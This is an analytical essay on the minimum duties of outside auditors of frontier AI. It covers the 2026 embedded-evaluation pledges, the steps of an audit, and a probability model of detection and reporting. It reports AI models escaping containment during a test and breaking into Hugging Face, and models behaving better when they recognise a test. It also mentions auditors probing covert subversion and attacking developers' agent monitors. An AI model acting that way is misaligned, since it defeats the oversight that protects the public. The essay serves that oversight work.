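# The minimum duties of third-party auditors of frontier AI systems

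## What an outside audit of a frontier AI system is

In an outside audit of a frontier AI system, someone who does not work for the system's developer checks how the system behaves, or how the developer manages the system's dangers, and reports the result to others. Non-profit research groups, firms and government institutes have done these audits since about 2023, mostly under private agreements with developers. In the autumn of 2026, the audits became an issue in US national politics.

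"Frontier" refers to the most capable AI systems of the day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how to audit them, counts a general-purpose model or system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. An unchanged system can therefore lose frontier status as the best systems improve.

An evaluation is a test of a model. Evaluators usually give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses (NPR, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. Others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or taking actions that nobody asked for. Some methods take much more work than others. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which covers the first year of UK AISI, Britain's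 government testing institute, lists automated question sets, tasks in which a model must find a "flag" hidden in a target computer, long probing by human experts, and studies of whether people do better at a task with the model's help than with existing tools such as internet search.

An audit is broader than an evaluation. The auditor uses evidence, much of it private, to check whether a developer's claim is true or whether the developer meets a standard it ought to meet. An evaluation can supply some of that evidence, but testing a model can't show who approved its release or whether staff followed the company's rules. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the whole organisation. They point out that harm can come from a model that the company only uses internally.

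In an embedded evaluation, the auditor works at the developer for a period and has nearly the same access as an employee: a company laptop, a desk, internal tools, and colleagues who can answer questions.

People in the field do not use these words consistently. The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, refers to "an independent external auditor or evaluator" as if the two were the same. OpenAI prefers "assessor", and METR, a non-profit, calls some of its audits "external reviews". The assurances of a financial audit also do not carry over to an AI audit. In its first year, UK AISI judged the science too immature for a test to certify a system as safe, and evaluators who spoke to NPR in September 2026 were hardly more confident.

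### Developer, auditor and relying party

Every audit involves three parties. The developer is the company that builds the AI system. The auditor is the outside person or organisation that examines it, whatever their title. The relying party is anyone who acts on the auditor's report without being able to check it, such as a regulator, an investor, a hospital choosing software or a member of the public.

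An outside auditor is needed because the developer holds nearly all the evidence and gains from a favourable report. The evidence includes the unreleased models, the training records, the logs of internal use, and the staff who remember which tests went badly. By mid-September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the two developers at the centre of that year's events, had both filed confidential paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The people a failure would hurt see only the product and what the developer chooses to publish. Brundage and colleagues note that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

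Publishing everything would remove the imbalance, but few people want that because some details of safety work would help attackers and others would help competitors. Anthropic gave both reasons when it described its own arrangement with outside evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports this arrangement as an exchange in which the evaluators get deep access and, in return, share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

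With an outside audit, the relying party no longer has to trust the developer, but they do have to trust an auditor whom the developer chose and need not invite back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". As of late September 2026, NPR found no law requiring developers to admit outside evaluators; the European Union's AI Act only recommends them.

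### Who the auditors are

CNBC (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, most of them non-profits, and names METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce. Of the three, METR has the longest public record in the events described below. It began as a team within another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in 2023. METR's own list of its work, *Updates* (2026), includes tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models before release, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and two exercises in which staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents.

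METR received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced around $71 million in commitments raised over the previous six months. The two figures are not quite comparable, since commitments may pay out over several years, but METR's funding has clearly grown a lot. It still had fewer than 50 full-time staff when CNBC counted, while developers employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. Other non-profits specialise, such as SecureBio, which tests models' knowledge of biology.

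Commercial firms do some of the same work. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, works with Anthropic. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models and sells a platform for doing so.

Governments test models too. Britain's institute began building its team in November 2023. A year later it ran its first joint test with its American counterpart, now called CAISI, on an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. State bodies can draw on national-security knowledge that private groups lack, and their findings can be concrete. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two previously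 unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control about half the time.

### The pledges of September 2026

Demand for auditors rose sharply after a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped containment during a test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had also seen its models act beyond the boundaries of their tests. On 9 September an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the dangers of the technology. Three days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress and promised to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", as quoted in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026). The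 evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same", as quoted in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO's call to pace AI development* (2026).

By late November the two companies had announced these arrangements:

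| Auditor | Developer | Announced | Agreed work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faculty (Accenture) | Anthropic | September | Model evaluations, adversarial testing, and checks on whether models behave as intended |
| METR | Anthropic | 15 October | Six staff with employee-level access, who may report on risks, incidents and company practices |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | 15 October | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report |
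| Apollo Research | OpenAI | 16 November | Six staff for four months, on whether models could covertly work against their developer |
| METR | OpenAI | 16 November | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | 16 November | Six weeks, on the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | 16 November | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

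METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to what the two men promised. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and internal systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, but no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic likened the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but the state sends bank examiners, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Faculty's position is less clear, because NPR reported in September that its staff would have employee-like access, but by mid-October Anthropic was placing METR alone in its top tier.

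OpenAI's four agreements look more like a set of limited projects. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Both points seem fair. The programme may well grow, but the access OpenAI announced in November is not employee-like.

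### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one audit, from the agreement on its terms to the final report. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI illustrates the early stages well because many of its terms are public. METR's completed reviews of Anthropic's work better illustrate the later ones.

An outside audit starts with the choice of auditor, which the developer usually makes. The developer can pick a firm that depends on its goodwill or lacks the skill to find much. Anthropic's choice of Faculty immediately raised the question of dependence, because Accenture has a separate business promoting Anthropic's tools to companies. Anthropic (2025) had announced in December 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture staff would train on its Claude models. Faculty may still do excellent work, but anyone who relies on the audit and knows of the tie has reason to discount a favorable result.

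The two sides then sign a contract covering matters such as confidentiality, length, payment and publication. Brundage and colleagues say these contracts are custom-written and rarely public, and that developers can use them to influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A clause that lets the developer block the report is especially important to check for. Of Anthropic's three tiers of auditors, only the lowest, which includes SecureBio, needs the company's approval to publish.

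The next part of an audit is its scope, the questions the auditor will answer. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims are worth auditing because they are definite enough to turn out false. But an auditor could answer every question in the contract correctly and still leave readers with a mistaken idea of how safe the company is, because of what the scope omits. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

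Access determines how well the auditor can answer the remaining questions. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see relevant code and datasets, the results of training runs with available records of the models' reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models, which it can query. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, though it has agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable. An outsider will often struggle to tell those motives apart. Auditors can also run short of time. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four, while AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that 20 or more are often necessary.

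Then the auditor runs tests, reads documents and talks to people. For a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) worked from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Interviews are valuable because staff can tell an auditor what it has failed to ask about. Apollo, however, may hold substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, unless it brings the company in first. Even with full cooperation the work can go wrong here. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and may behave better for it. Sheer volume is another problem. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they rated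 "significantly worse" than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but this admission comes from the investigators' own report.)

The auditor now drafts a report containing a conclusion (the overall judgement) and as much of the evidence as the auditor can share. The usual temptation is to claim more than the evidence supports. Apollo has committed to listing the questions it could not assess. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every conclusion and the conditions under which it holds, because a change to the system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks.

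The developer reads the draft before publication. This is useful because the developer can correct factual errors and ask for redactions, the removal of specified information that would do harm in public, but the review can also turn into bargaining over the verdict. Apollo's terms try to prevent this by ruling out redactions whose only ground is that a finding is unfavourable. They still leave OpenAI a good deal of power over the evidence, because Apollo cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

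Publication is the last step, and the report can still fail there if it comes out too late to matter or has gaps that readers cannot see. Transluce, for example, will not be able to publish results about OpenAI's internal-only models. Some of METR's practices help. When it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text, described its review process in an appendix, and promised an updated review if later changes to the public version materially affected its opinion. It also assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons for them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers cannot check that statement, so its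 value to them depends on how much they trust METR.

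## How to decide which duties are minimal

An audit can go wrong at every step from the choice of auditor to publication, so a list with a duty against each failure would be long. A developer could satisfy nine duties out of ten, advertise the nine, and leave out the one that made the report believable. An auditor with fewer than 50 staff also can't bargain for every duty at once. So before turning to published standards such as AEF-1, it helps to have a test for which duties an audit cannot do without.

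### The removal test

Whether a duty is minimal depends on what would happen if no auditor fulfilled it and everything else stayed the same. The duty is minimal if the audit could not take place, or if a relying party would learn nothing from the report.

A duty is minimal if, without it, the audit would not happen or readers would have no reason to believe the report. Voluntary audits need some duty of confidentiality because no developer would voluntarily let in an auditor that felt free to pass its trade secrets to competitors. The auditor must also keep editorial control away from the developer, because if the developer could rewrite the conclusion, readers would expect a favourable report whatever the auditor had found. Sharing test code is not a minimal duty. Withholding it stops other researchers from repeating the tests, which is a real loss, but the report is still informative if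 the auditor does everything else properly.

Testing duties one at a time can mislead, because some duties can substitute for others. For example, readers who can inspect every transcript have less need to trust that the auditor is independent, and vice versa. A report keeps some value if it lacks one of these safeguards, but very little if it lacks both. Such duties therefore have to be tested together, and the minimum is to keep at least one of them. In frontier AI, readers have to rely mostly on the auditor's independence, because much of the evidence must stay secret.

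Most duties can also be met to different degrees. An auditor with no access to a model can't test it, but SecureBio could still do some testing when it got four days with OpenAI's Astra instead of five. Setting a minimum for access means calculating how far a developer can cut it before the report no longer helps anyone make a decision.

### Where the method comes from

Auditors have tried something similar before. In *The philosophy of auditing*, Mautz and Sharaf (1961) proposed eight postulates. In their sense, a postulate is an assumption that a field can't verify directly but needs as a starting point, and that later knowledge may overturn. *The Postulate Systems of Auditing in the Evolution of the American Thought* (Almeida, 2015) describes their work as the first theoretical formulation of auditing.

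The first of the eight assumptions is that financial data are verifiable. Almeida points out that if they aren't, there is no reason for an audit. This is the removal test applied to an assumption. Mautz and Sharaf derived a lot from this first assumption, including a theory of evidence, verification procedures, the use of sampling, and some limits on an auditor's responsibility.

Most of the other postulates describe what a financial auditor may assume, such as that good internal controls make irregularities improbable and that consistent use of accepted accounting principles gives a fair picture of the company. Only the last two come close to being duties: the auditor acts exclusively as an auditor, and professional status brings corresponding obligations.

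The second postulate shows how easily an assumption can be confused with a duty. The web page *Philosophy of Auditing* reproduces it as saying there is "no necessary conflict of interest" between the auditor and the company's management, which means that conflict is avoidable and an honest audit is possible. Almeida paraphrases it as a statement that there may not be any conflict, which makes avoiding conflict a requirement. An audit needs both the assumption and the duty, because a duty to avoid conflict can help only if conflict is avoidable, and even then somebody has to avoid it.

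Some of Mautz and Sharaf's eight postulates would fail for frontier AI. They assumed that the information a company submits is free of collusive irregularities, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. They also assumed that what held in the past will hold in the future unless there is clear evidence otherwise, which is a poor guide to a system that its developer keeps changing. They offered the postulates as tentative, and the list would need changes before it could be used for frontier AI.

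Flint's later set of seven postulates, in *Philosophy and principles of auditing* (1988), applies more widely because it covers audits of conduct or performance as well as accounts. *Assumptions of auditing* (2016), an introduction for students, compares these postulates to the assumptions behind the economist's model of perfect competition, which fails if they don't hold. The table summarizes Flint's seven postulates. The consequences for AI in the right column are not Flint's.

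| Flint's postulate | An AI audit without it |
| --- | --- |
| The audited party is accountable to someone | Nobody has standing to demand an answer |
| The subject is too remote, complex or important for people to judge without an audit | Relying parties could check for themselves |
| The auditor is independent, and free of constraints on investigating and reporting | The developer can steer the tests or the verdict |
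| Evidence can verify the subject | The auditor can only offer an opinion |
| Standards exist, and a skilled person can compare conduct with them | "Safe" means whatever the developer wants it to mean |
| The auditor can state clearly how much credibility the audit adds | Readers mistake a narrow test for a general clearance |
| The audit produces an economic or social benefit | There is no reason to bear the cost |

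The third row translates most directly into duties because it covers independence, access and freedom to publish. The first row is harder to apply to AI. Porter (2008), in *The Role of the Tripartite Audit Function in Securing Corporate Accountability*, distinguishes being answerable from being accountable. People are answerable if someone has the right to ask them to explain themselves, but accountable only if an unsatisfactory answer exposes them to a sanction. A developer that volunteers for an audit faces no fine for a bad report. But Porter counts loss of popularity or position as a sanction, so the developer is still weakly accountable if a bad report would damage either.

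The closest relative of the removal test comes from the philosophy of law. In *The Concept of Law*, which also appeared in 1961, H. L. A. Hart asked why all lasting systems of law and morality share certain rules, such as restrictions on violence. He began with an aim, survival, which he felt entitled to assume because he was discussing arrangements for people who want to go on living and not the rules of a suicide club. To this he added five plain facts about people:

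- They can easily hurt one another.
- They are roughly equal in strength, so nobody can dominate the rest alone for long.
- Their concern for others is real but limited.
- The things they need are scarce.
- Their understanding and strength of will are limited.

Given the aim, the facts are reasons for rules. Vulnerability is a reason to restrict violence, and scarcity is a reason to have some form of property. Sanctions are justified in part because some people will take the benefits of the rules while breaking them. Hart called the result the minimum content of natural law. It depends on facts that could have been different. Hart pointed out that if humans had shells that protected them from each other's attacks, the rule against killing would lose its most obvious purpose.

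The same reasoning applies to auditing, where the much smaller aim is for a relying party to learn something true about an AI system from someone other than its developer. Developers hold the evidence, so auditors need access to it. Developers also gain from favorable findings, and auditors, though mostly honest, are aware of who pays them and who might not hire them again, so they need independence. Auditors have limited time and skill, so they must be competent and admit what they couldn't check. Some of what they see would do damage if the wrong people got it, so they must keep it confidential. If one of these facts changes, the duty based on it may no longer apply. For example, if a developer had already published its models, training records and internal messages, its auditor would have few of the developer's secrets to keep.

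### The credibility condition, in numbers

A definition from financial auditing lets us calculate how much a report loses when a duty fails. *Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines the quality of an audit as the probability, as the market assesses it, that the auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng) lists this as one of the two most cited definitions in the field. The other, "greater assurance of high financial reporting quality", is less useful here because it doesn't separate finding a problem from reporting it.

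Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that an AI system has a serious defect. Let d be the chance that the auditor detects the defect if it exists, and r the chance that the auditor reports a defect it has detected. Assume the auditor never raises a false alarm.

Of 1,000 such systems, about 200 have a serious defect. An auditor with d = 0.8 and r = 1 finds and reports 160 of these, so the other 40 get a clean report, along with the 800 sound systems. The chance that a system with a clean report is defective is therefore 40 in 840, or 4.8%, down from 20% before the audit. If the same auditor reports only a quarter of what it finds, it exposes 40 defective systems and gives the other 160 a clean report. The chance of a defect after a clean report is then 160 in 960, or 16.7%.

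If p is the chance of a defect before the audit, the chance after a clean report is p(1 − dr) / (1 − p·dr).

| Chance of detection (d) | Chance of reporting (r) | Share of systems with a clean report | Chance of a defect after a clean report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 1 | 84% | 4.8% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 96% | 16.7% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 96% | 16.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 99% | 19.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 100% | 20% |

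The second and third rows give the same answer because only the product of d and r matters. An auditor who sees nearly everything but is afraid to speak is as useful to the reader as a fearless one who sees very little. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues say in *Public vs Private Bodies*, a comparison of audits in nine high-risk industries, that audit quality depends on independence, competence and access. Competence and access mostly raise d, and independence mostly raises r. Independence can also affect d, since an auditor who would rather not find anything may not look very hard.

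Because the two chances multiply, improving one does little good while the other stays low. If the auditor reports everything, raising d from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the chance of a defect from 16.7% to 4.8%. If the auditor reports only a quarter of its findings, the same improvement lowers it only from 19.2% to 16.7%. So when a developer announces generous access, it is also worth checking who controls the report.

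The credibility condition requires that a relying party can learn something from the report. Taken literally, this is very easy to meet, since even lowering the estimated chance of a serious defect from 20% to 16.7% would count. Usually, though, a report matters only if it can change a decision. Suppose a hospital puts the chance of a serious defect at 20% and will buy a system only if that chance is below 10%. A clean report lowers it enough only if d × r, the share of serious defects that the auditor both catches and reports, is above roughly 0.56. An auditor who reports everything must then catch at least 56% of serious defects, and one who catches 80% must report about 70% of those.

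All this assumes that readers know d and r, but in practice they have to guess. A reader who believes that the auditor reports everything it finds, when it reports only a quarter, will put the risk at 4.8% when it is 16.7%. The hospital that would have refused the system at 20% now buys it, and might have been better off with no audit. So an auditor needs to be independent, and outsiders need some way to tell that it is.

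The calculation also assumes that a hidden defect results in a clean report, as it does when an auditor softens its verdict. A developer with a veto can instead block the report. Readers can take the missing report as a warning only if they know the audit took place. Worse, a developer that hires auditors quietly can keep trying until one of them finds nothing. If three auditors each have an independent 80% chance of catching a defect, there is a 49% chance that at least one misses it. If the developer publishes one clean report and withholds the other two, the clean report lowers the risk only to about 11%. *Toward a Philosophy of Auditing* (Mautz, 1972) raises a similar concern about financial audits, where managements might "shop for accounting principles" among competing firms. Announcing each engagement when it starts makes this kind of shopping much harder.

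The 20% and the other inputs are invented, and real estimates for frontier AI would be hard to get. The conclusions about how the two chances combine don't depend on the exact figures.

### The participation condition

When no law compels it, a developer will let an auditor in only if it expects to gain more from a credible report than to lose through leaks. This means G > q × L, where G is the report's value to the developer, q is the probability of a leak, and L is the loss a leak would cause. In another invented example, if the report is worth $10 million and the leak of a training method would cost $1 billion, the developer should refuse any auditor it thinks more than 1% likely to leak. An auditor can meet the condition by using secure computers and vetted staff to lower q, or by agreeing not to see the most valuable secrets, which lowers L. For example, METR's access at Anthropic excluded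 model architecture, which hinders METR little if its questions don't depend on the architecture.

The gain, G, is not straightforward, because outsiders who understand how reliable an auditor is will not, on average, think better of the developer after the audit. In the example with d = 0.8 and r = 1, there is an 84% chance of a clean report, which lowers the estimated risk to 4.8%, and a 16% chance of a bad one, which raises it to 100%. The weighted average is 20%, the same as before the audit. A developer that knows no more about its system than outsiders do, and benefits in proportion to their trust, therefore has no expected gain from the audit.

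Developers volunteer anyway, so they must have other reasons. A developer might believe its system is better than outsiders think. It might need to meet an important customer's or investor's threshold, like the hospital's 10%. Or it might fear what people will infer from a refusal, especially after a rival has agreed. Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge on the same day Amodei made it, which fits this last explanation but doesn't prove it.

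A developer that knows about a serious defect, by contrast, would like an audit that looks credible but has a low r. It can get one through a confidentiality clause broad enough to cover embarrassing findings as well as trade secrets. The participation condition supports protecting trade secrets such as training methods, because that lowers the expected cost of leaks. It does not support keeping the verdict secret, which only lowers r.

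Stein and colleagues argue that the choice between public and private auditors should depend partly on the harm that could follow from unauthorised use of an auditor's information. Partly for that reason, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially tests of the model's internals. A public body can offer security clearances that a small non-profit can't. The evidence is suggestive at most, because Stein and colleagues observed which arrangements the nine industries they studied had chosen and did not measure how well the audits worked.

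### What a legal mandate changes

The case for confidentiality so far depends on developers being able to refuse an audit. If a law compels them to admit auditors, the participation condition no longer applies, and any duty whose only purpose was to get the developer's consent loses its justification. For example, an auditor would no longer have to let the developer decide which employees can be interviewed or how long the engagement lasts.

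Some duties would still be justified under a mandate, on other grounds. Secrecy about how to make a pathogen protects the public whether or not the developer agreed to the audit. Letting the developer read a draft still catches factual errors. Staff who cooperate only because the law requires it may hand over the bare minimum, so an auditor may still want to promise them discretion to keep d high. But these grounds justify fewer restrictions than the developer's consent did, and anyone who wants to keep a restriction should have to say which ground applies. In the cybersecurity of American nuclear plants, one of the industries Stein and colleagues studied, public bodies collect evidence alongside the plants' own staff and judge the results, even though the information is highly sensitive.

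A mandate can also make credibility harder to achieve. According to Sean M. O'Connor, the modern problem of auditor independence arguably began when American securities laws made financial audits compulsory in the 1930s. The audit became a standard cost of doing business. Auditors were supposed to serve an "investing public" that neither hired nor fired them, while the audited company's board managed the relationship. A company that needs a certificate by law may just want the cheapest one, whereas a company that pays for a voluntary audit wants to persuade somebody and so has some reason to choose an auditor people believe.

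When audits are mandatory, the minimal duties can include less confidentiality, but rules about who selects and pays the auditor matter more, because the developer no longer has its own reasons to want a credible auditor. An experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat tested rules of this kind (see the section on independence).

### Objections

The removal test requires a purpose for the audit, and people disagree about what that purpose is. This disagreement is long-standing in financial auditing. Porter describes how, during the twentieth century, company managers became answerable not only to shareholders and creditors but also to employees, customers and eventually society at large. Their responsibilities also grew from the honest use of funds to include pollution and corporate governance. Milton Friedman, whom she cites as the best-known opponent, thought that managers' responsibility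 was to make money for the owners within the law. Mautz rejected both the view that management is the auditor's client and the newer slogan that the public is. He thought auditors owed their primary loyalty to the shareholders and had lesser obligations to everyone else. Tax Research UK's *A new definition of the purpose of audit* (2021) takes a much broader view, with a list that includes past and future employees, the tax authority, local communities and journalists.

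The test needs only the part of the purpose that these people share. Whoever the audit is for, they must be able to learn something from it that they couldn't safely take the company's word for. If the company writes the auditor's verdict, the audit is as useless to Friedman's shareholders as it is to a journalist. *Robert K. Mautz*, a set of teaching notes on Mautz and Sharaf, says, "We cannot start reasoning or thinking without a starting point", and this one assumes very little.

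The dispute still affects whether some duties are minimal. Publication isn't a minimal duty if the only relying party is a developer's own board, because a confidential report is enough. If the relying parties include the public, somebody has to tell the public what the auditor concluded. Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges of September 2026 in public and offered them as a reason for public trust, so it seems fair to require public reporting of their auditors' conclusions.

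A philosopher might object that being necessary for a practice doesn't make a duty moral. A price-fixing cartel can't survive unless its members keep its secrets, but nobody thinks this morally obliges them to do so. Likewise, it doesn't follow from the fact that audits require confidentiality that an auditor ought to maintain it.

This is correct, and the test shouldn't claim otherwise. It yields conditional conclusions: anyone who offers an audit must do certain things or else what they offer isn't one. Hart's argument had the same form, since his facts are reasons for rules only for people who want to survive. The moral force comes from somewhere else. An auditor who publishes a report invites strangers to rely on it, knowing that they can't check it. To do this while hiding that the developer controlled the verdict is to deceive them, and the wrongness of deceiving people doesn't depend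 on any theory of auditing. The auditor's promise of confidentiality to the developer has moral weight too, but it is the weight of a promise, and promises can give way. (A doctor's duty of confidentiality has a different basis, which a later section examines.)

Mautz discussed a case in which a promise of this kind might not bind the auditor. The management of Penn Central, an American railway company, tried to set up an air transport business, although a 1958 law forbade rail carriers to do so, and the company was later fined $70,000. Mautz asked his audience to suppose that the auditors had known. The profession's rule required them to keep quiet, and the fine was probably too small to matter to the accounts of such a big company. His tentative answer was that managers who are clearly breaking the law have little claim on the auditor's loyalty. He thought that auditors might have to withdraw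 from the engagement, but not that they had to hold a press conference. That seems about right for a violation that led to a $70,000 fine. If an AI auditor found a serious danger to the public, however, withdrawing silently would protect the auditor's reputation but leave the public at risk.

The strongest practical objection is that an audit can pass the removal test and still mainly serve the companies. Hart saw the equivalent problem in his own theory, where a legal system can contain all the minimum protections but extend them only to some people, as slave-owning societies did.

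Some campaigners against superintelligence argue that evaluations make sense only if somebody will stop a dangerous system once evaluators find it, and that no law ensures that. They say developers ought to show that their systems are safe, but the existence of evaluators encourages people to let development continue until an outsider proves that a particular system is dangerous. The campaigners add that evaluators have reasons to be polite, because they depend on developers for access and many of their staff used to work for developers. When evaluators say nothing about extinction, the campaigners argue, the public concludes that there is nothing to worry about. METR's chief executive once said in an interview that she wouldn't describe its work up to then as meaningful oversight, partly because non-disclosure terms left it without formal permission to warn anyone.

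Work on other kinds of audit supports the general worry. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, warn that companies can use even a well-executed audit to disguise deeper failures. Their example is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, which claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups using a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal and ethical complaints about where the company got its pictures of faces.

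Part of this objection applies the removal test. If evaluators hold back findings because they fear losing access, then r is low and their reports fail the credibility condition. Readers who don't realise this are in the same position as the hospital that thinks the risk is 4.8%. Here the critics are right by the method's own standard, and the remedy is to enforce the minimal duties or stop calling the result an audit. They are also right about silence that readers take as reassurance, which an auditor can partly remedy by stating what it did not examine. The objection that auditors employ people who used to work for developers is weaker. Few people understand these systems and most of them learned at the developers, so a former job is a reason to look at what an auditor has done but is otherwise little evidence against it.

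The rest of the objection still holds, because an honest and accurate report can go to someone who lacks the power or the will to act on it. Raji and colleagues include what happens after an audit, such as disclosure and any requirement to act on the results, among the five features that designers of an audit system have to decide. Most of that is outside the auditor's control, so no list of auditors' duties can guarantee that audits do more good than harm.

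There is little evidence on whether voluntary audits make binding rules more or less likely. They may make them less likely by reducing the pressure on legislators and using money and talent that could have gone into campaigning for a law. But they may also make rules easier to pass, because legislators find it hard to require something that nobody knows how to do. If competent auditors already exist, a law only has to require developers to let them in. I find it more plausible that audits help bring about binding rules if they meet the credibility condition, and hinder them otherwise.

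## The minimum conditions that evaluators, companies and regulators have published

Since August 2025, evaluators, developers and governments have all published terms for outside audits. Each group stood to gain from the terms it proposed, so a duty's presence on one group's list is weak evidence that audits need it. Comparing the lists is more useful, because a group sometimes accepts a term that goes against its own interests.

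### AEF-1

AEF-1 is a standard for third-party evaluations of AI systems. It is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published it on 4 December 2025. Transluce founded and chairs the network, according to Transluce's *Governance*. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists the other founding members as METR, SecureBio, the research institute RAND, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, the Collective Intelligence Project, Meridian Labs and the Princeton team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites Conrad Stosz as AEF-1's first author. Stosz is a former acting director of CAISI and now heads governance at Transluce.

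SecureBio, which helped to develop the AEF-1 standard, groups its requirements under five headings. An evaluator must obtain sufficient access and resources, minimise conflicts of interest, keep control of its own analysis, describe its methods and results openly, and protect sensitive information. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) gives more detail on access and resources and on control of the analysis. The minimum access AEF-1 requires is open-ended querying, which lets the evaluator put its own questions to the model, and the ideal is access to the model's internals. The evaluator also needs enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and freedom to decide the scope, the methods and how to present the results.

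Requirements this general leave many details to the evaluator. SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one the public will use, and another without safety filters, since an attacker may get around the filters. It shows developers its draft so they can point out confidential business information, but they may not remove a result because it makes them look bad. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether this materially affects its conclusions.

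AEF-1 is stricter about control than about other conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a hostile blog post, quotes the relevant clauses. Section 2.2 requires that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator", while Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts. An evaluator partly owned by the developer's competitor can therefore meet the standard by disclosing the stake. Disclosure is easier on a small field than a ban would be, and it lets readers lower their estimate of r, the chance that an auditor reports what it finds, though they have to guess how far.

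The checklist turns the standard into questions about a single evaluation. One of them is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Readers can compare answers to a fixed question across reports, which they can't do with custom-written contracts that nobody publishes. But the answers are only as informative as the wording allows. According to Bak-Coleman, METR recorded "No" for simultaneous employment in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. (The section on independence returns to gaps of this kind.)

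The Forum names three early adopters. Transluce applied AEF-1 to a mental health evaluation, METR to its *Frontier Risk Report*, and SecureBio to all its model assessments. All three are founding members, and each employs at least one of the standard's authors, so their adoption mostly shows that the people who wrote AEF-1 can work with it. METR's report is a little more informative, because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part and evidently accepted an auditor that publishes the checklist. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* also says that the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models sold in Europe, has endorsed "key provisions". It is unclear which provisions these are, so the endorsement counts for less.

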